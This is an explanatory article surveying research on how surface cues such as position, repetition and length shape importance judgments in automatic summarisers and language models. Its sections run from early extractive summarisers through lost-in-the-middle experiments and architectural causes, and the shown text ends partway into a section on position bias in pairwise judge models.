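# Surface cues and importance judgments in language models

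## What importance is, and how a surface cue can stand in for it

People use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise reports, weigh evidence and grade answers. Each task requires judging which information matters and how much. A model's judgment can depend on the content of a text, but it can also depend on surface cues, which are features of presentation, such as position, repetition, length or tone, that can change while the content stays the same. Programmers built such cues into the first automatic summarisers in 1958, and today's models can learn them from training data without anyone intending it.

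A forty-page inspection report on a road bridge might open with flaking paint and blocked drains, then return to the paint in four later chapters. The inspector mentions only once, in a sentence on page 19 between paragraphs on lamp posts and signs, that a crack in a weld of the main girder has grown from 4 to 11 millimetres since last year. An official deciding whether lorries may keep crossing the bridge needs that sentence more than anything else in the report, but a summariser that judged importance by position and repetition would report the paint instead.

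### Importance and its neighbours

Importance is how much a piece of information matters for a stated purpose and reader. For a contractor pricing the repainting, the paint is important and the crack is not. An engineer who measured the crack last week learns little from page 19, but the official learns a lot.

People disagree widely about what is important in a text when nobody states a purpose. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers summarise 100 news articles, averaging 16.6 sentences each, and highlight the sentences on which they based each summary. In one version the workers covered whatever they thought most important; in the other they had to answer three questions about the article. At least three workers agreed on 0.6 sentences per article in the open version and 1.4 in the version with questions. All five agreed on 0.028 sentences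 per article without questions and 0.251 with them, about nine times as many. The workers agreed much more when they had a purpose, but still on only a small part of each article.

Salience is the priority that a model or person gives to a piece of information, whether or not the information deserves it. Researchers infer observed salience from behaviour, for example from what a model keeps in a short summary. Stated salience is the rating a model gives when someone asks it how important something is.

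Importance also differs from truth, relevance and quality. If the inspector misread the gauge, the sentence about the crack is false but still the first thing to check, while an accurate figure for the painted area can be trivial. Information is relevant in the everyday sense if it bears on the question at all. All eleven findings are relevant to the condition of the bridge, but they differ in importance. Quality describes a whole answer or document and covers its style, accuracy and completeness, so a well-written summary can still omit the crack.

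### Why cues carry information

Writers arrange texts to help their readers, so the arrangement is evidence of what they thought important. *A Modifiable Routine for Connecting Related Sentences of English Text*, an early chapter on automatic abstracting, compares abstracting to underlining the key sentences of a text on an unfamiliar topic, which a person can do by following the clues that hold the text together. The chapter distinguishes important sentences, which the text's organisation marks out, from interesting ones, which only someone who knows the subject can pick. A program that works from organisation will find the interesting sentences only where the author treated them as important.

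Hans Peter Luhn of IBM relied mainly on repetition. In *The Automatic Creation of Literature Abstracts* (1958), he described a program that scanned an article on an IBM 704 computer, scored its words and then its sentences, and printed the highest-scoring sentences as an "auto-abstract". According to *The Identification of Important Concepts in Highly Structured Technical Papers* (Paice and Jones, 1993), the program used a table to remove prepositions, articles and other common function words, then treated the most frequent remaining word stems as significant. Each sentence received the score of its best cluster of significant words, and sentences above a threshold went into the abstract. Luhn also excluded rare words. The textbook chapter *Automatic Text Analysis* notes that his upper and lower frequency cut-offs were somewhat arbitrary and that users had to find them by trial and error.

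Luhn's justification was that authors mention important concepts many times. That is plausible, but the program relies on the reverse inference, from many mentions to importance, which fails whenever an author also repeats minor matters. In *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences*, Rath, Resnick and Savage (1961) compared frequency-based programs with people who chose representative sentences from the same texts. The programs hardly differed from one another, while the people differed considerably more. But there was very little agreement between people and programs, so the programs' consistency didn't show that they had found the sentences readers would choose.

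Other researchers added position and wording. Baxendale, also in 1958, took the first sentence as the topic sentence in 85% of cases, according to *A comprehensive review of automatic text summarization techniques* (2023). Edmundson (1969), in *New Methods in Automatic Extracting*, combined four signals: cue words, frequent content words ("key" words), overlap with the title and headings, and the location of the sentence. Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, writes Edmundson's score for an extract as a sum over its sentences:

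score = Σ (α₁ · Cue + α₂ · Key + α₃ · Title + α₄ · Location)

The α's are adjustable weights. Edmundson compared the output with extracts people had made by hand, and found that the three new signals contributed more than frequency to good extracts. According to Paice and Jones, early programs counted expressions such as "important" and "definitely" in a sentence's favour, and expressions such as "perhaps" and "unclear" against it. These programs favoured confident wording by design, whereas experimenters who test language models today treat that preference as a possible fault.

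Position has worked best as a cue to importance in news, where reporters put the most newsworthy facts first and the background later, an arrangement known as the inverted pyramid. When Kryściński and colleagues had readers mark the most important sentences in 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, nearly 60% of the selections fell in the first third of the article, about 25% in the second and 15% in the last. The lead baseline uses the opening of a story as its summary, and the version called Lead-3 uses the first three sentences. Researchers usually score summaries with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. *Leveraging Lead Bias for Zero-shot Abstractive News Summarization* (2019) reports that Lead-3 had higher ROUGE scores than many deep-learning systems on CNN/Daily Mail and New York Times articles.

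Human readers rated the openings highly too. Wasson, in *Using Leading Text for News Summaries*, recounts a trial on 250 news documents in which analysts accepted 74% of the summaries from a sentence-selection program and 92% of plain opening extracts. Wasson then ran a larger test at LEXIS-NEXIS, a commercial news and legal database, with 2,727 documents and opening extracts that grew longer with the document. The rate of acceptance depended heavily on the kind of document:

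| Kind of document | Number | Openings accepted as summaries |
|---|---|---|
| General news | 1,951 | 94.1% |
| Television transcripts | 499 | 70.3% |
| Newsbriefs (several stories in one document) | 191 | 24.6% |
| Lists, such as stock quotes | 86 | 12.8% |

Even within general news, analysts accepted only 48.3% of review openings. Interviews follow a different pattern. *MediaSum* (2021) divided broadcast transcripts into 100 equal parts and counted where the words of the summary occurred. These words clustered at the start of both CNN and NPR programmes, and many also appeared near the end of NPR programmes.

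An automatic system that learns the news pattern tends to apply it even to articles that don't follow it. In *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization*, Grenander, Dong and colleagues (2019) ranked test articles by how far down the best summary sentences appeared. On the 100 articles where they appeared earliest, Lead-3, which uses the first three sentences as the summary, had an average ROUGE score of 46.2, close to the 50.5 of the best possible three-sentence extract. On the 100 where they appeared latest, Lead-3 scored 20.2 and the best extract 42.2. BanditSum, a neural network, scored 43.1 on the early articles and 21.6 on the late ones, so even with training it did little better than Lead-3 on the late articles. Over 68% of the sentences it selected were among the first three in their article. One story in the collection opens with rhetorical questions about standing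 up for one's beliefs, so Lead-3 returns those questions as the summary and omits the news that an Indiana pizzeria had shut down after an online threat.

This reliance on position comes from the training data. *Classify or Select* (2016) trained a summariser on documents with shuffled sentences, and the summariser learned a weight of 0.20 for position, against 9.69 for its measure of a sentence's salience.

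### Peyrard's formal account

All of these programs use signals that correlate with importance, without defining it. Peyrard offers a definition. The theory treats a text as a distribution over semantic units, which are atomic pieces of information. Let S(u), D(u) and K(u) be the share of unit u in a summary, in the source document and in the reader's background knowledge. Peyrard then defines three quantities, here without a constant in the first:

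- Redundancy(S) = Σ S(u) · log S(u). This is the negative of Shannon's entropy, and it is lowest when the summary gives every unit equal space.
- Relevance(S, D) = Σ S(u) · log D(u). It is high when the summary concentrates on units that are prominent in the source, a narrower meaning than the everyday one.
- Informativeness(S, K) = −Σ S(u) · log K(u). It is high when the summary contains units that the reader does not yet know.

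The importance of a single unit then has the form

Importance(u) = (1/C) · D(u)^α / K(u)^β

where α and β set the strength of relevance and informativeness, and C makes the values sum to one. Peyrard derives this from four requirements. Of two units that the reader knows equally well, the one more prominent in the source must count for more. Of two equally prominent units, the less familiar one must count for more. Information must add up as it does in Shannon's theory, so that log Importance(u) is a weighted sum of log D(u) and log K(u) plus a constant. The two comparisons fix the signs of the weights, positive for D and negative for K. The last requirement, that the values sum to one, fixes C.

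A good summary should match this distribution as closely as possible. Peyrard measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the information lost when one distribution stands in for another. Written out, and leaving aside a constant, the score of a summary is

score(S) = −Redundancy(S) + α · Relevance(S, D) + β · Informativeness(S, K)

Frequency affects importance through D(u). Suppose the inspector mentions the paint 12 times, the drains 7 times and the crack once, so that D is 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and that the official's K after last year's report is 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. With α = β = 1, the crack receives 0.57 of the total importance and the paint 0.23. If the inspector doubles the mentions of paint without adding any information, the crack drops to 0.46 and the paint rises to 0.37. For a reader whose K is the same for all three subjects, importance equals relative frequency,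 so the crack gets 0.05 in the original report.

Peyrard allows D(u) to stand for the frequency of a unit, the likelihood that the text entails it, or its contribution to the meaning of the whole. Repeating a statement changes only the frequency, so the theory does not require repetition to make a statement more important. In practice, though, words are easy to count while contributions to meaning are hard to measure, and Peyrard's own experiments use word counts.

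Those experiments compared the score with human assessments of summary content in two public evaluations, held in 2008 and 2009, each of which covered more than fifty systems. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order, the score's ranking of ordinary summaries agreed with the human ranking at 0.294, compared with 0.212 for relevance alone and 0.215 for Edmundson's formula. For update summaries, whose reader has already seen an earlier set of documents, the score reached 0.211 and Edmundson's formula 0.205. Only the update task had a realistic K, because for ordinary summaries Peyrard assumed that the reader knew every word of the source equally well. The experiments therefore give rather little support to the part of the theory that concerns the reader.

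The formula also has to represent a reader's purpose through K. Peyrard suggests encoding the reader's question by giving a low K(u) to the units that bear on it. The formula has no separate term for consequences, such as the possible girder failure that makes the crack matter.

### Cue effects and content effects

Write s(c, k) for the weight that a model gives to content c when it appears with surface cue k. The weight might be a rating, a probability of inclusion in a summary, or some other measured response. Two averages then describe how the judgment behaves:

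cue effect at c = average of |s(c, k′) − s(c, k)| over pairs of cues k and k′

content effect at k = average of |s(c′, k) − s(c, k)| over pairs of contents c and c′

The cue effect is how much a judgment changes when the cue changes and the content stays fixed. The content effect is how much it changes when the content changes and the cues stay fixed. Both are absolute values, but experimenters who compare only two versions often keep the sign to show the direction of the change. Two inputs that differ only in one chosen feature form a counterfactual pair. If that feature is an item's position in the input, the cue effect is a position bias.

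A judgment can show both effects at once. Imagine that a model rates two of the bridge findings from 0 to 10, with each finding placed once on the first page and once in the middle:

| | First page | Middle page |
|---|---|---|
| Crack in the girder | 9 | 5 |
| Flaking paint | 7 | 3 |

The content effect is 2, and it is in the right direction because the crack scores higher than the paint when both are in the same position. The cue effect is 4. In the actual report, the paint comes first and scores 7, while the crack comes in the middle and scores 5. When the two effects add up, as they do here, giving the less important item the favourable position reverses the correct order if the cue effect is larger than the content effect. The effects don't always add up, since a model might rate the crack at 9 wherever it appears, and position might affect only the paint's score. This is one reason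 to vary content and cues together in a factorial test.

Whether a cue effect is an error depends on what other information the model has. If a reader has time for only one page, position is good evidence of importance, as the news experiments show. Once a reader has read the whole report, knows its purpose and understands what a growing crack means, the page number should add nothing. A reader who cannot judge the content, for instance because the engineering is too specialised, is right to give some weight to the author's emphasis. If the question is what the inspector considered most important, the emphasis is part of the answer.

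Holding the content fixed is harder in practice than in the formula. When Grenander and colleagues reversed the order of sentences in their news articles, BanditSum's average ROUGE score fell from 33.9 to 20.7, but reversal also makes a text less coherent. They therefore tried a smaller change, adding one sentence from another article at the top and leaving the rest in order, and the score fell to 31.7. A copy of BanditSum trained on shuffled articles scored 30.9 on the original order and 29.8 on the reversed order, so the reversed articles still contained most of what a system needed to choose good sentences.

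### The models and five kinds of judgment

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. Attention combines information across tokens. For each token it processes, the model computes weights over the tokens available to it, and these weights sum to one. The weights can depend on a token's position as well as its meaning, so position can affect the output. An attention weight is a quantity internal to the model, not a measure of importance.

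A judge model is a language model prompted to score answers or choose between them. A reward model learns to score answers from preferences between them. Developers use its scores to train another model, so a cue effect in the reward model can spread to that model. A thinking model is trained to write extended reasoning before it answers.

Experiments on surface cues measure five different judgments:

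| Judgment | A test with the bridge report | What the experimenter records |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Ask how long the crack is | Whether the answer is correct |
| Believing | Ask whether the crack has grown, when documents conflict | Which claim the model accepts |
| Preferring | Show two summaries of the report | Which one the model chooses |
| Rating | Ask how important the crack is, from 1 to 5 | The number (stated salience) |
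| Selecting | Ask for a summary in fifty words | What the summary contains (observed salience) |

A result on one of these tasks does not settle another, because the tasks measure different things. The lost-in-the-middle effect, in which accuracy drops when the needed information is in the middle of a long input, concerns finding information. A model that cannot find the crack is unlikely to select it, but a model that can answer a direct question about the crack may still leave it out of a summary, where no question points to it. The illusory truth effect, people's tendency to judge repeated statements truer, concerns belief, and a model can accept that the paint is flaking without ranking it as important. A preference between two summaries depends on style and length as well as the choice of content.

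A model's importance ratings only partly match its selections, even though rating and selecting look closest to each other. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two on medical abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts. It measured selection by tracking which questions a reader could still answer as the models' summaries became shorter, and presented the results as content salience maps. The models also rated the importance of the same questions from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between a model's ratings and its own selections averaged 0.33, ranging from 0.12 for OLMo, a small open model, to 0.56 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Human experts' ratings of the questions had an average correlation of 0.32 with the models' ratings and 0.24 with their selections.

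## Where a fact stands in a long input

An official who asks a chatbot for the length of a crack in a bridge girder should get the same answer whether the report gives it on page 1, 19 or 40. Researchers test this by moving a fact to different places in a long input while keeping the question and the other text the same. These experiments measure how well a model finds the fact. In 2023, position bias could make a model answer worse with the right document in its input than with no documents at all. In larger recent models, the effect is often a few percentage points, though it is much bigger in some languages and task formats.

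### The 2023 experiment

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with an answer in a known Wikipedia paragraph. For every question they assembled 10, 20 or 30 passages. One contained the answer. The others were distractors, which a search system had chosen because they matched the question closely but lacked the answer. Liu and colleagues moved the answer passage to different places in the list and counted a response as correct if it included an accepted answer. They also tested each model with no passages, so that it had to rely on what it had learned in training, and with the answer passage alone. With 20 passages, the models had these accuracies, in per cent:

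| Model | No passages | Answer 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Answer passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores form a U, with the highest accuracy when the answer is at the start of the input, the lowest when it is in the middle, and a partial recovery at the end. Moving the answer from first to tenth place lowered accuracy by 22 points, although the input contained the same information. Adding distractors to the passage with the answer lowered accuracy by 12.5 points even when that passage came first. The other models' curves are less regular. Claude-1.3 varied by only 4.2 points, and LongChat-13B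 did well at the start but recovered little at the end.

GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse when the answer was in the tenth search result than when it answered from memory. The instructions may explain part of this. Liu and colleagues told the models to answer only from the supplied search results, which could have led a model that missed the right passage to drop an answer it remembered or take a wrong one from another passage. The other three models did better with the search results than from memory, wherever the answer appeared.

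Models might also have learned that search engines list the best results first. To check this, Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer came first and rose slightly when it came elsewhere, so this expectation may explain some of the advantage of the first place. But the U-shaped pattern remained, even when they replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia passages, which made the right passage much easier to recognise.

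A second task used meaningless input. The model received a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of a given one. Claude-1.3 made almost no mistakes. The accuracy of the GPT-3.5-Turbo version with a 16,000-token window fell to 45.6% when the requested pair was at the worst position in the longest list. When Liu and colleagues put the requested identifier before the list as well as after it, the same model answered every item correctly. Repeating the question in this way hardly changed how accuracy varied with position in the document task, which suggests that models fail at copying a string and at answering from prose for partly different reasons.

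A further test used ordinary search results, where any number of passages might contain the answer. Going from 20 passages to 50 raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by only about 1.5 points, even though the longer lists contained the answer more often.

### Newer models and other languages

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the document test on eight models. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, has 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion, and the set also included OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each test used 20 passages, five positions and 500 questions per language, and none of the models wrote extended reasoning first. The table shows the gap between the best and worst position, in percentage points:

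| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still did best with the answer near the start or end, but the differences are small. In English, a gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500. The gap is the highest of five scores minus the lowest, so a model whose answers changed at random with the order would also show one. The English figures for the larger models are therefore hard to distinguish from no position bias. Both DeepSeek models had gaps of more than 6 points in Arabic, which are harder to attribute to chance.

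The drop from 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 2.1 for GPT-5.2 somewhat overstates the progress. Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random from the same dataset, whereas the main 2023 test used passages that a search engine had retrieved as similar to the question. The two tests also used different questions. Within the Qwen3 family, where the test was the same for all sizes, most of the improvement in English came between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, with little gain beyond that.

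Li and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions with four short answers. They ran MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, four times, with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, and so on. The model usually favored the first option, and the results did not show a U-shaped pattern. Because A always came first, the test can't distinguish a preference for the first position from a preference for the letter A. Judge models make a similar choice when they compare two answers.

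The gap depended heavily on the prompt. Qwen3-1.7B had a gap of 15.3 points when it answered directly, 5.1 when the prompt added "Let's think step by step", and 56.9 when the prompt included five solved examples without reasoning. Those examples also raised the gap of the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 from 1.6 to 10.1. Li and colleagues suggest that the examples may have their own bias, for instance if some letters are the correct answer more often than others.

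Results in English did not carry over to other languages. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 2.2 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. However, GPT-5.2's gap was only 2.7 in the Chinese document test. A single figure for a model's position bias is therefore of little use unless the task, language and prompt are reported with it.

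Thinking models had flatter curves in both tasks. Li and colleagues call them nearly immune to position, based on DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in thinking mode. The improvement was clearer for V3.2, because V4 already showed little bias in the multiple-choice test without thinking. V4's overall score on that test was lower when it reasoned at length.

Li and colleagues examined 65 document questions that V3.2 answered correctly at more positions with thinking than without, to see what the reasoning added. Without thinking, the model failed to compare or reconcile conflicting passages in 38.4% of them. In 27.7% it cited passages but not the most relevant one, and the remaining 33.9% had no visible explanation. So extra reasoning seems to help the model weigh passages as well as locate them.

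### How much of the context window the input fills

Experiments with much longer inputs have not always found a dip in the middle. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, proposed that the relevant quantity is the share of the context window that the input occupies:

relative length = input length / context window

They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The relevant text was a few sentences, for example that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, which they placed at the start, middle or end of unrelated text. They then increased the unrelated text until the input filled between 6% and 100% of the window. Two differences in accuracy describe the result:

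primacy = accuracy at the start − accuracy in the middle

recency = accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle

The lost-in-the-middle effect is present when a model does better with facts both at the start and at the end of the input than with facts in the middle. On average across models, the effect was strongest when the input filled no more than half of the context window. Beyond that point the advantage of the end persisted, but the advantage of the start shrank and in some cases reversed. When the input filled the window, Llama-3-70B did best with information at the end and worst with information at the start. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, had found a similar pattern. Models generally favoured the most recent text, and in long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start.

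Whether page 19 of the bridge report is a disadvantage therefore depends on the size of the model's context window. Forty pages might come to 25,000 tokens, which is about a fifth of a 128,000-token window but more than three quarters of a 32,000-token one. Under the pattern Veseli and colleagues describe, a model with the larger window would find the crack less reliably on page 19 than on page 1, while a model with the smaller window might find it more reliably on page 19.

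The 2023 results fit this account poorly in one respect. Twenty passages averaged 2,946 tokens, about 72% of the standard GPT-3.5-Turbo's 4,000-token window and 18% of the 16,000-token version's. If input length relative to the window determined the shape of the accuracy curve, the two versions should have differed, with the standard one losing much of its advantage at the start. Instead, their accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other at all five positions. One possible reason is that the advertised window matters less than the lengths of text a model trained on, and the two versions may have shared much of their training.

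Veseli and colleagues also tested whether position affects reasoning itself, apart from its effect on finding facts in the input. They paired each reasoning question, such as whether Samantha is younger than Julian, with a question about a stated fact, such as whether Julie is younger than Julian. Qwen-2.5-32B answered 82% of the reasoning questions correctly when it got the stated fact right, and 38% when it did not. When the models got the fact right, position had much less influence on their reasoning, and for some models accuracy barely changed with position. Much of the position bias in reasoning seems to come from failures to find the premises.

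### Causes inside the model

Most chatbots use causal attention, so each position can use information only from its own token and earlier ones. The first token is therefore available at every position, and the last only at its own. This difference accumulates over the model's dozens of attention layers.

Suppose an input has three tokens, and each one spreads its attention equally over itself and the tokens before it. In the first layer, the last position takes a third of its information from each token. By the second layer, half of the information at the middle position comes from the first token, so when the last position draws on the middle one, it also receives more of the first token indirectly. After two layers, the first token accounts for 61% of the information that reaches the last position.

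Two other parts of the design favour recent tokens. Residual connections add each layer's result to the existing representation of a token instead of replacing it, so every position keeps some of its own information. Position encodings, the signals that supply the order of the tokens, often favour nearby tokens as well. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, combine attention and residual connections in one matrix per layer:

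R = (1 − λ) · I + λ · A

A contains the attention weights, including any effect of the position encoding. I is the identity matrix, in which each token keeps only its own information, and λ is the share that comes from attention. The product of these matrices over all layers shows how much each input token influences the last position, where the model predicts the next token. In the three-token example, with λ = ½ in the residual case, the influences are:

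| | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two layers, attention only | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Two layers with residual connections | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The values in the last row already form a shallow U, although the tokens have no content. Wu and colleagues proved in 2025 that in a model with only attention, more layers would push all the influence onto the first token. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the total amount of attention mixing over all layers determines whether this happens.

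Their theory predicts that the architecture largely fixes the profile of influence, whatever the text is about. They tested it on 30 combinations of ten models and several text collections. For each, they measured how strongly the predicted next token reacted to small changes in every input token, and compared this profile with the theory's. On average, the attention-only theory misplaced the influence by 62% of the length of the text, a version with λ fixed at one half by 60%, and a version with λ measured separately in each layer by 9%. When they strengthened or weakened the attention part of six models, the profile shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

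These results concern influence on the next token, mostly in inputs of 256 tokens. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to question answering for future work. The link isn't obvious, because a token can have a strong average influence without helping a model retrieve a particular fact.

Direct measurements in small models also point to causes unrelated to content. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) slid a ten-word window through eight texts, so that the same words passed through every position, and estimated how much each position contributed to the prediction at each layer. In four models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B, these profiles hardly changed when the words were scrambled (correlation above 0.99). The last two positions accounted for 30% to 40% of the importance in early layers, and the word just before the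 prediction accounted for nearly all of it by the final layer. The first positions had a weaker advantage, which faded with depth.

That fading doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that causal attention builds up an advantage for early tokens over the layers, because the two studies measure different things. Herasimchyk and colleagues trace influence back to the original input token, while Rahimi and colleagues measure the importance of each position at a given layer. By a late layer, information from the first words may already have moved into later positions, where it counts towards recency.

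### The curve as an adaptation to training

People who study a list of words also recall the first and last ones best, which psychologists call the serial-position effect. Some consider it a sensible use of limited memory, since recent information is more likely to be needed again. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, apply the idea to language models. They argue that some training text requires information from anywhere in the input and some requires mainly the latest part, and that a model that learns to handle both kinds develops a U-shaped curve.

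They tested this by training two versions of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In free recall, the model had to reproduce the whole list in any order, so every item mattered equally. In the running-span task, it had to reproduce only the last one to seven items. Models trained on free recall learned to reproduce almost everything, beginning with the start of the list. Models trained on the running span recalled the last items best. When the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together, their accuracy took the U shape. The Llama model still recalled nearly every item after joint training, but it began from both ends of the list.

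In free recall, a model can start anywhere in the list, but answering a question about a document requires specific information. Salvatore and colleagues therefore added a task in which the model saw a list of symbols, then a short stretch from that list, and had to continue the stretch. Accuracy was almost perfect both when stretches came from anywhere in the list and when they came from near the end. Training on both kinds of stretches together again produced a U-shaped curve, though it was much shallower in the Llama model.

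The training task directly explains the preference for the end, but free recall treats all positions alike, so the preference for the start needs another explanation. Salvatore and colleagues found this preference for the start in a recurrent network, which also processes text in order, but not in T5, whose encoder can use both earlier and later tokens. Both results fit the causal attention explanation.

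They also examined attention sinks, which are tokens at the very start of an input that receive a large share of attention although they carry little meaning. When they disrupted the layers with strong sinks, free recall fell most for the first item, and the GPT-2 models with joint training no longer showed a U-shaped recall curve. Performance on the running-span task hardly changed. The intervention affected whole layers, so it may have damaged more than the sinks. But disrupting attention to other positions lowered recall only near those positions, which suggests that the sinks help with recall across the whole list.

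The architectural account predicts a similar profile in any model with the same design, whatever its training. The adaptation account predicts that the curve will change with the training tasks. Several of the 2023 results bear on these predictions:

- Flan-UL2, an encoder–decoder model that, like T5, can use later tokens when it processes earlier ones, varied by only 1.9 points across positions on inputs no longer than those in its training. This supports a role for causal attention. On longer inputs it showed the U as well, which causal attention in the decoder's input cannot explain, because the encoder has no such restriction.
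- Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters favoured only the end, while the versions with 13 and 70 billion favoured both ends. Causal attention alone therefore does not determine the shape.
- MPT-30B had the U both before and after its training on instructions, so that stage did not create it.

*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports a more direct test of the training account. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on questions whose answers lay in short segments anywhere within a long input, and the drop in performance for information in the middle largely disappeared. So training can overcome whatever preference the architecture creates. The list experiments show that a mixture of demands is enough to produce a U-shaped curve, but they do not measure how often ordinary training text requires early, middle or late information. The origin of the curve in commercial models therefore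 remains uncertain.

### Access to a fact and judgment of its importance

In almost all of these experiments, the question specifies which fact the model must find. Someone who asks how long the crack is has already decided that the crack matters, and the model only has to locate the sentence and copy the number. The random identifiers in the 2023 test matter to no one. Even a flat curve would therefore show only that the model finds a requested fact equally well at every position, and the model could still omit the crack from a summary.

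In the document test, the model has to judge which of several similar passages answers the question. Only one does, and the others should be ignored. When sources are all relevant but disagree, the model faces a different problem, because it has to decide how much weight each deserves.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, assembled 5,781 such cases. About half test belief. In these, the model must work out the correct answer from conflicting evidence, such as a true scientific finding alongside plausible false ones. The others test selection by asking for a balanced summary of several political views, of reports at different levels of detail, or of different people with the same name.

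To test whether a model represents the conflict internally, Yang and colleagues first trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate inputs with a conflict from versions without one. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random conflicting input above a random consistent one, so 0.5 is chance. AUC exceeded 0.85 in the middle and later layers for most kinds of conflict. The exception was news articles that disagreed through emphasis and choice of facts without contradicting one another, for which AUC stayed near 0.5.

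The consistent versions had some of the evidence removed, so the classifier might have detected the amount of text instead of the conflict. The news articles make this explanation somewhat less likely, because their consistent versions also lost evidence and the classifier still failed. It remains possible for the other types. Even if a classifier can detect a conflict from a model's activations, the model might not use that information when it answers.

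To measure how much each source contributed to a summary, Yang and colleagues calculated how much its presence raised the probability that a small separate model gave to that summary, averaged over different combinations of sources. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the first source contributed far more than an equal share:

| Task | Average number of sources | Equal share, approximately | Share of first source | Share of first source after shuffling |
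|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the same name | 2.94 | 34% | 69.0% | 59.0% |
| Different levels of detail | 5.36 | 19% | 38.4% | 35.3% |
| Opposing views | 4.48 | 22% | 35.0% | 47.4% |

The column after shuffling matters most, because the datasets might have listed the fullest or best-known source first. The first source still dominated after the random reordering, including in GPT-OSS-20B. All seven models in the study, among them GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gave larger shares to earlier sources. The small model that produced these figures also uses causal attention and could have its own position bias. But on 108 summaries, the resulting measure of balance agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

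Yang and colleagues describe the pattern as trust in earlier evidence, which goes beyond what they measured for summaries. Giving most of a summary to the first of two people called Peter Cusack does not mean the model believes that description more than the other. The shares of space show a position bias in selection, which favours the start of the input rather than both ends, as a U-shaped bias would.

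The tests of belief offer less direct evidence. Yang and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's activations for all the sources together and the mean of its activations for each source alone. The combined activations leaned towards the first source at every layer. Adding a correction in the opposite direction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about facts that change over time from 19.5% to 38.7%. A correction that only increased the model's reliance on its input as a whole raised it to 34.7%. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from closer attention to all the sources, and only the smaller remainder is evidence of a better balance between the first source and the rest.

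## Order and length when a model compares two answers

Developers often compare chatbots by giving a judge model a question and two answers and asking which answer is better. This method, called pairwise judging, is much cheaper than asking people. The judge's preference between whole answers should depend on their content, but it can also depend on their order and length. In 2023, order alone could decide most verdicts. Many newer judges are far less sensitive to order, but some still reward extra length that adds no information.

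### The swap test

To test for position bias, an experimenter shows the judge answers A and B in that order, then B and A, and counts how often the verdict reverses. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, call this share the conflict rate:

conflict rate = pairs with different verdicts in the two orders / all pairs

Suppose a judge scores two summaries of the bridge report. Summary A deserves 7.0 and summary B deserves 6.5, but the judge adds one point to whichever summary it reads first:

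| Order | Score of A | Score of B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 8.0 | 6.5 | A |
| B first | 7.0 | 7.5 | B |
| Average of both orders | 7.5 | 7.0 | A |

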